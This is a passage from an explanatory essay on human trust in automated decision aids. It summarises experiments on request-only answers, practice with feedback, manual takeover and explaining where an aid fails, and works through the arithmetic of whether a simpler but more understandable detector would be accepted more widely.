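An aid that gives its answer only on request is a compromise. In the second Sydney experiment, half of the students requested an answer for seven or fewer of the 240 easy images, so they saw very few of the mistakes that would have been most obvious to them. They were right on 61 percent of the hard images overall. In the first experiment, where the algorithm's answer to some images appeared automatically, students judging the same kind of dots were right on 60 percent of the hard images that came with an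 answer. The two experiments used different students and somewhat different rules, but there is no sign that having to ask did any harm.

However, asking the algorithm takes time. It took a second to respond, longer than each soldier slide stayed on the screen. A person also has to know when to ask, and someone who is wrong but confident won't see a need to.

### Practice

Practice with feedback lets a student learn how good an aid is before she has to rely on it. She would need only a little practice for aids that differ as much as those in the example above. Suppose she knows she errs on one slide in five and decides to accept any detector that makes four or fewer errors on 20 practice slides. She would accept the superior detector about 96 percent of the time and the inferior one about 5 percent of the time. But if one detector erred on 15 percent of slides and another on 25 percent, she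 would need roughly 170 slides to tell them apart as reliably.

The evidence would allow her to conclude this, but she might not. The students in the payment experiments saw 200 slides, and most of those who knew their aid was better still refused it.

Practice may help more with learning when to use an aid. In the second Sydney experiment, some students practised only on easy images, while others also did 80 hard ones, with feedback but without the algorithm. The extra practice barely improved students' own performance, but those who had it later asked for the algorithm's answer on 40 percent of hard images, compared with 30 percent in the other group. Both groups asked on only 8 percent of easy images, so the extra practice increased reliance only where it was useful. Since the students had not yet used the algorithm, they must have learned mainly about their own limits.

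The order in which people see an aid succeed and fail during practice also affects their trust. Lee and See cite a 1998 experiment by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which an unreliable start kept trust and reliance low even after the aid improved, while trust held up better when a reliable aid got worse. A trainer could build trust by starting with a run of successes, but that trust would be slow to fall if the aid later became less reliable. Early failures can also be useful. Among the engineering students who ran the simulated life support system, those who had seen an early failure were less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis.

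People also benefit from doing the job by hand now and then. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants who took over a monitoring task for ten minutes were afterwards substantially better at noticing when the automation failed. The drawback is that they had to work without the automation's help for those ten minutes, which is a real burden for a busy crew.

### Saying where the aid fails

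People tolerate faults better when they can predict them. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that trust can grow despite a regular fault if operators find a way to work around it. They also describe research by Masalonis (2000), in which training helped air traffic controllers trust their decision aids more appropriately when the aids' reliability varied with the situation.

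This remedy targets specificity most directly, but the baggage-screening experiment shows that describing the aid's weakness may not be enough. Students who read that the system confused harmless objects with weapons took longer and did not detect more weapons.

The third Sydney experiment tested much more explicit advice. Half of the students read that they could get 70 percent of the hard images right by using the algorithm for those images, and that nobody in the previous experiment had managed more than 65 percent. After each block of trials, they saw how much better or worse they would have done by following this advice. These students asked for the algorithm's answer on 56 percent of hard images and got 65 percent of hard images right, compared with 47 percent and 63 percent for the other students. Either difference could be due to chance. Students with the advice got more than 65 percent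 of the hard images right in an average of 4.2 of the six blocks, compared with 3.3 for the others, but the researchers made this comparison only after finding no overall effect.

The advice may have added little because most students had already worked out where they needed help. Some also told the researchers that they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and describing its strengths would not remove that motive.

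The algorithm in these experiments was equally accurate on easy and hard images, but the students' accuracy varied. Telling people the conditions in which an aid performs poorly is therefore not enough, because they may perform even worse in the same conditions. A gunner who errs on 40 percent of foggy scenes would be wrong to ignore a detector in fog because it errs on 30 percent of them.

He also has to recognise the conditions in time to use the advice. A display could help him do this. Lee and See describe a 1996 experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin in which more reliable sources of information appeared at a different brightness from less reliable ones, and people gave the reliable sources more weight. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2024) proposes that AI systems assess and explain their own trustworthiness so that people can adjust how they use them.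 Such a system would need to detect when it is likely to be wrong, but if an aid misidentifies a shadow as a soldier, its estimate of its own certainty may be just as inaccurate.

Designers could instead build an aid whose failures are easier to describe. Lee and See suggest, as a question for research, that a simpler but less capable machine may sometimes be better than a more capable one that people can't understand. Suppose only a third of students accept a detector that makes 20 errors, and the rest make 40 errors on their own. The average is then about 33 errors. A simpler detector that makes 25 errors would lower that average if more than 44 percent of students accepted it. The simpler machine would therefore help only if people accepted it more readily.
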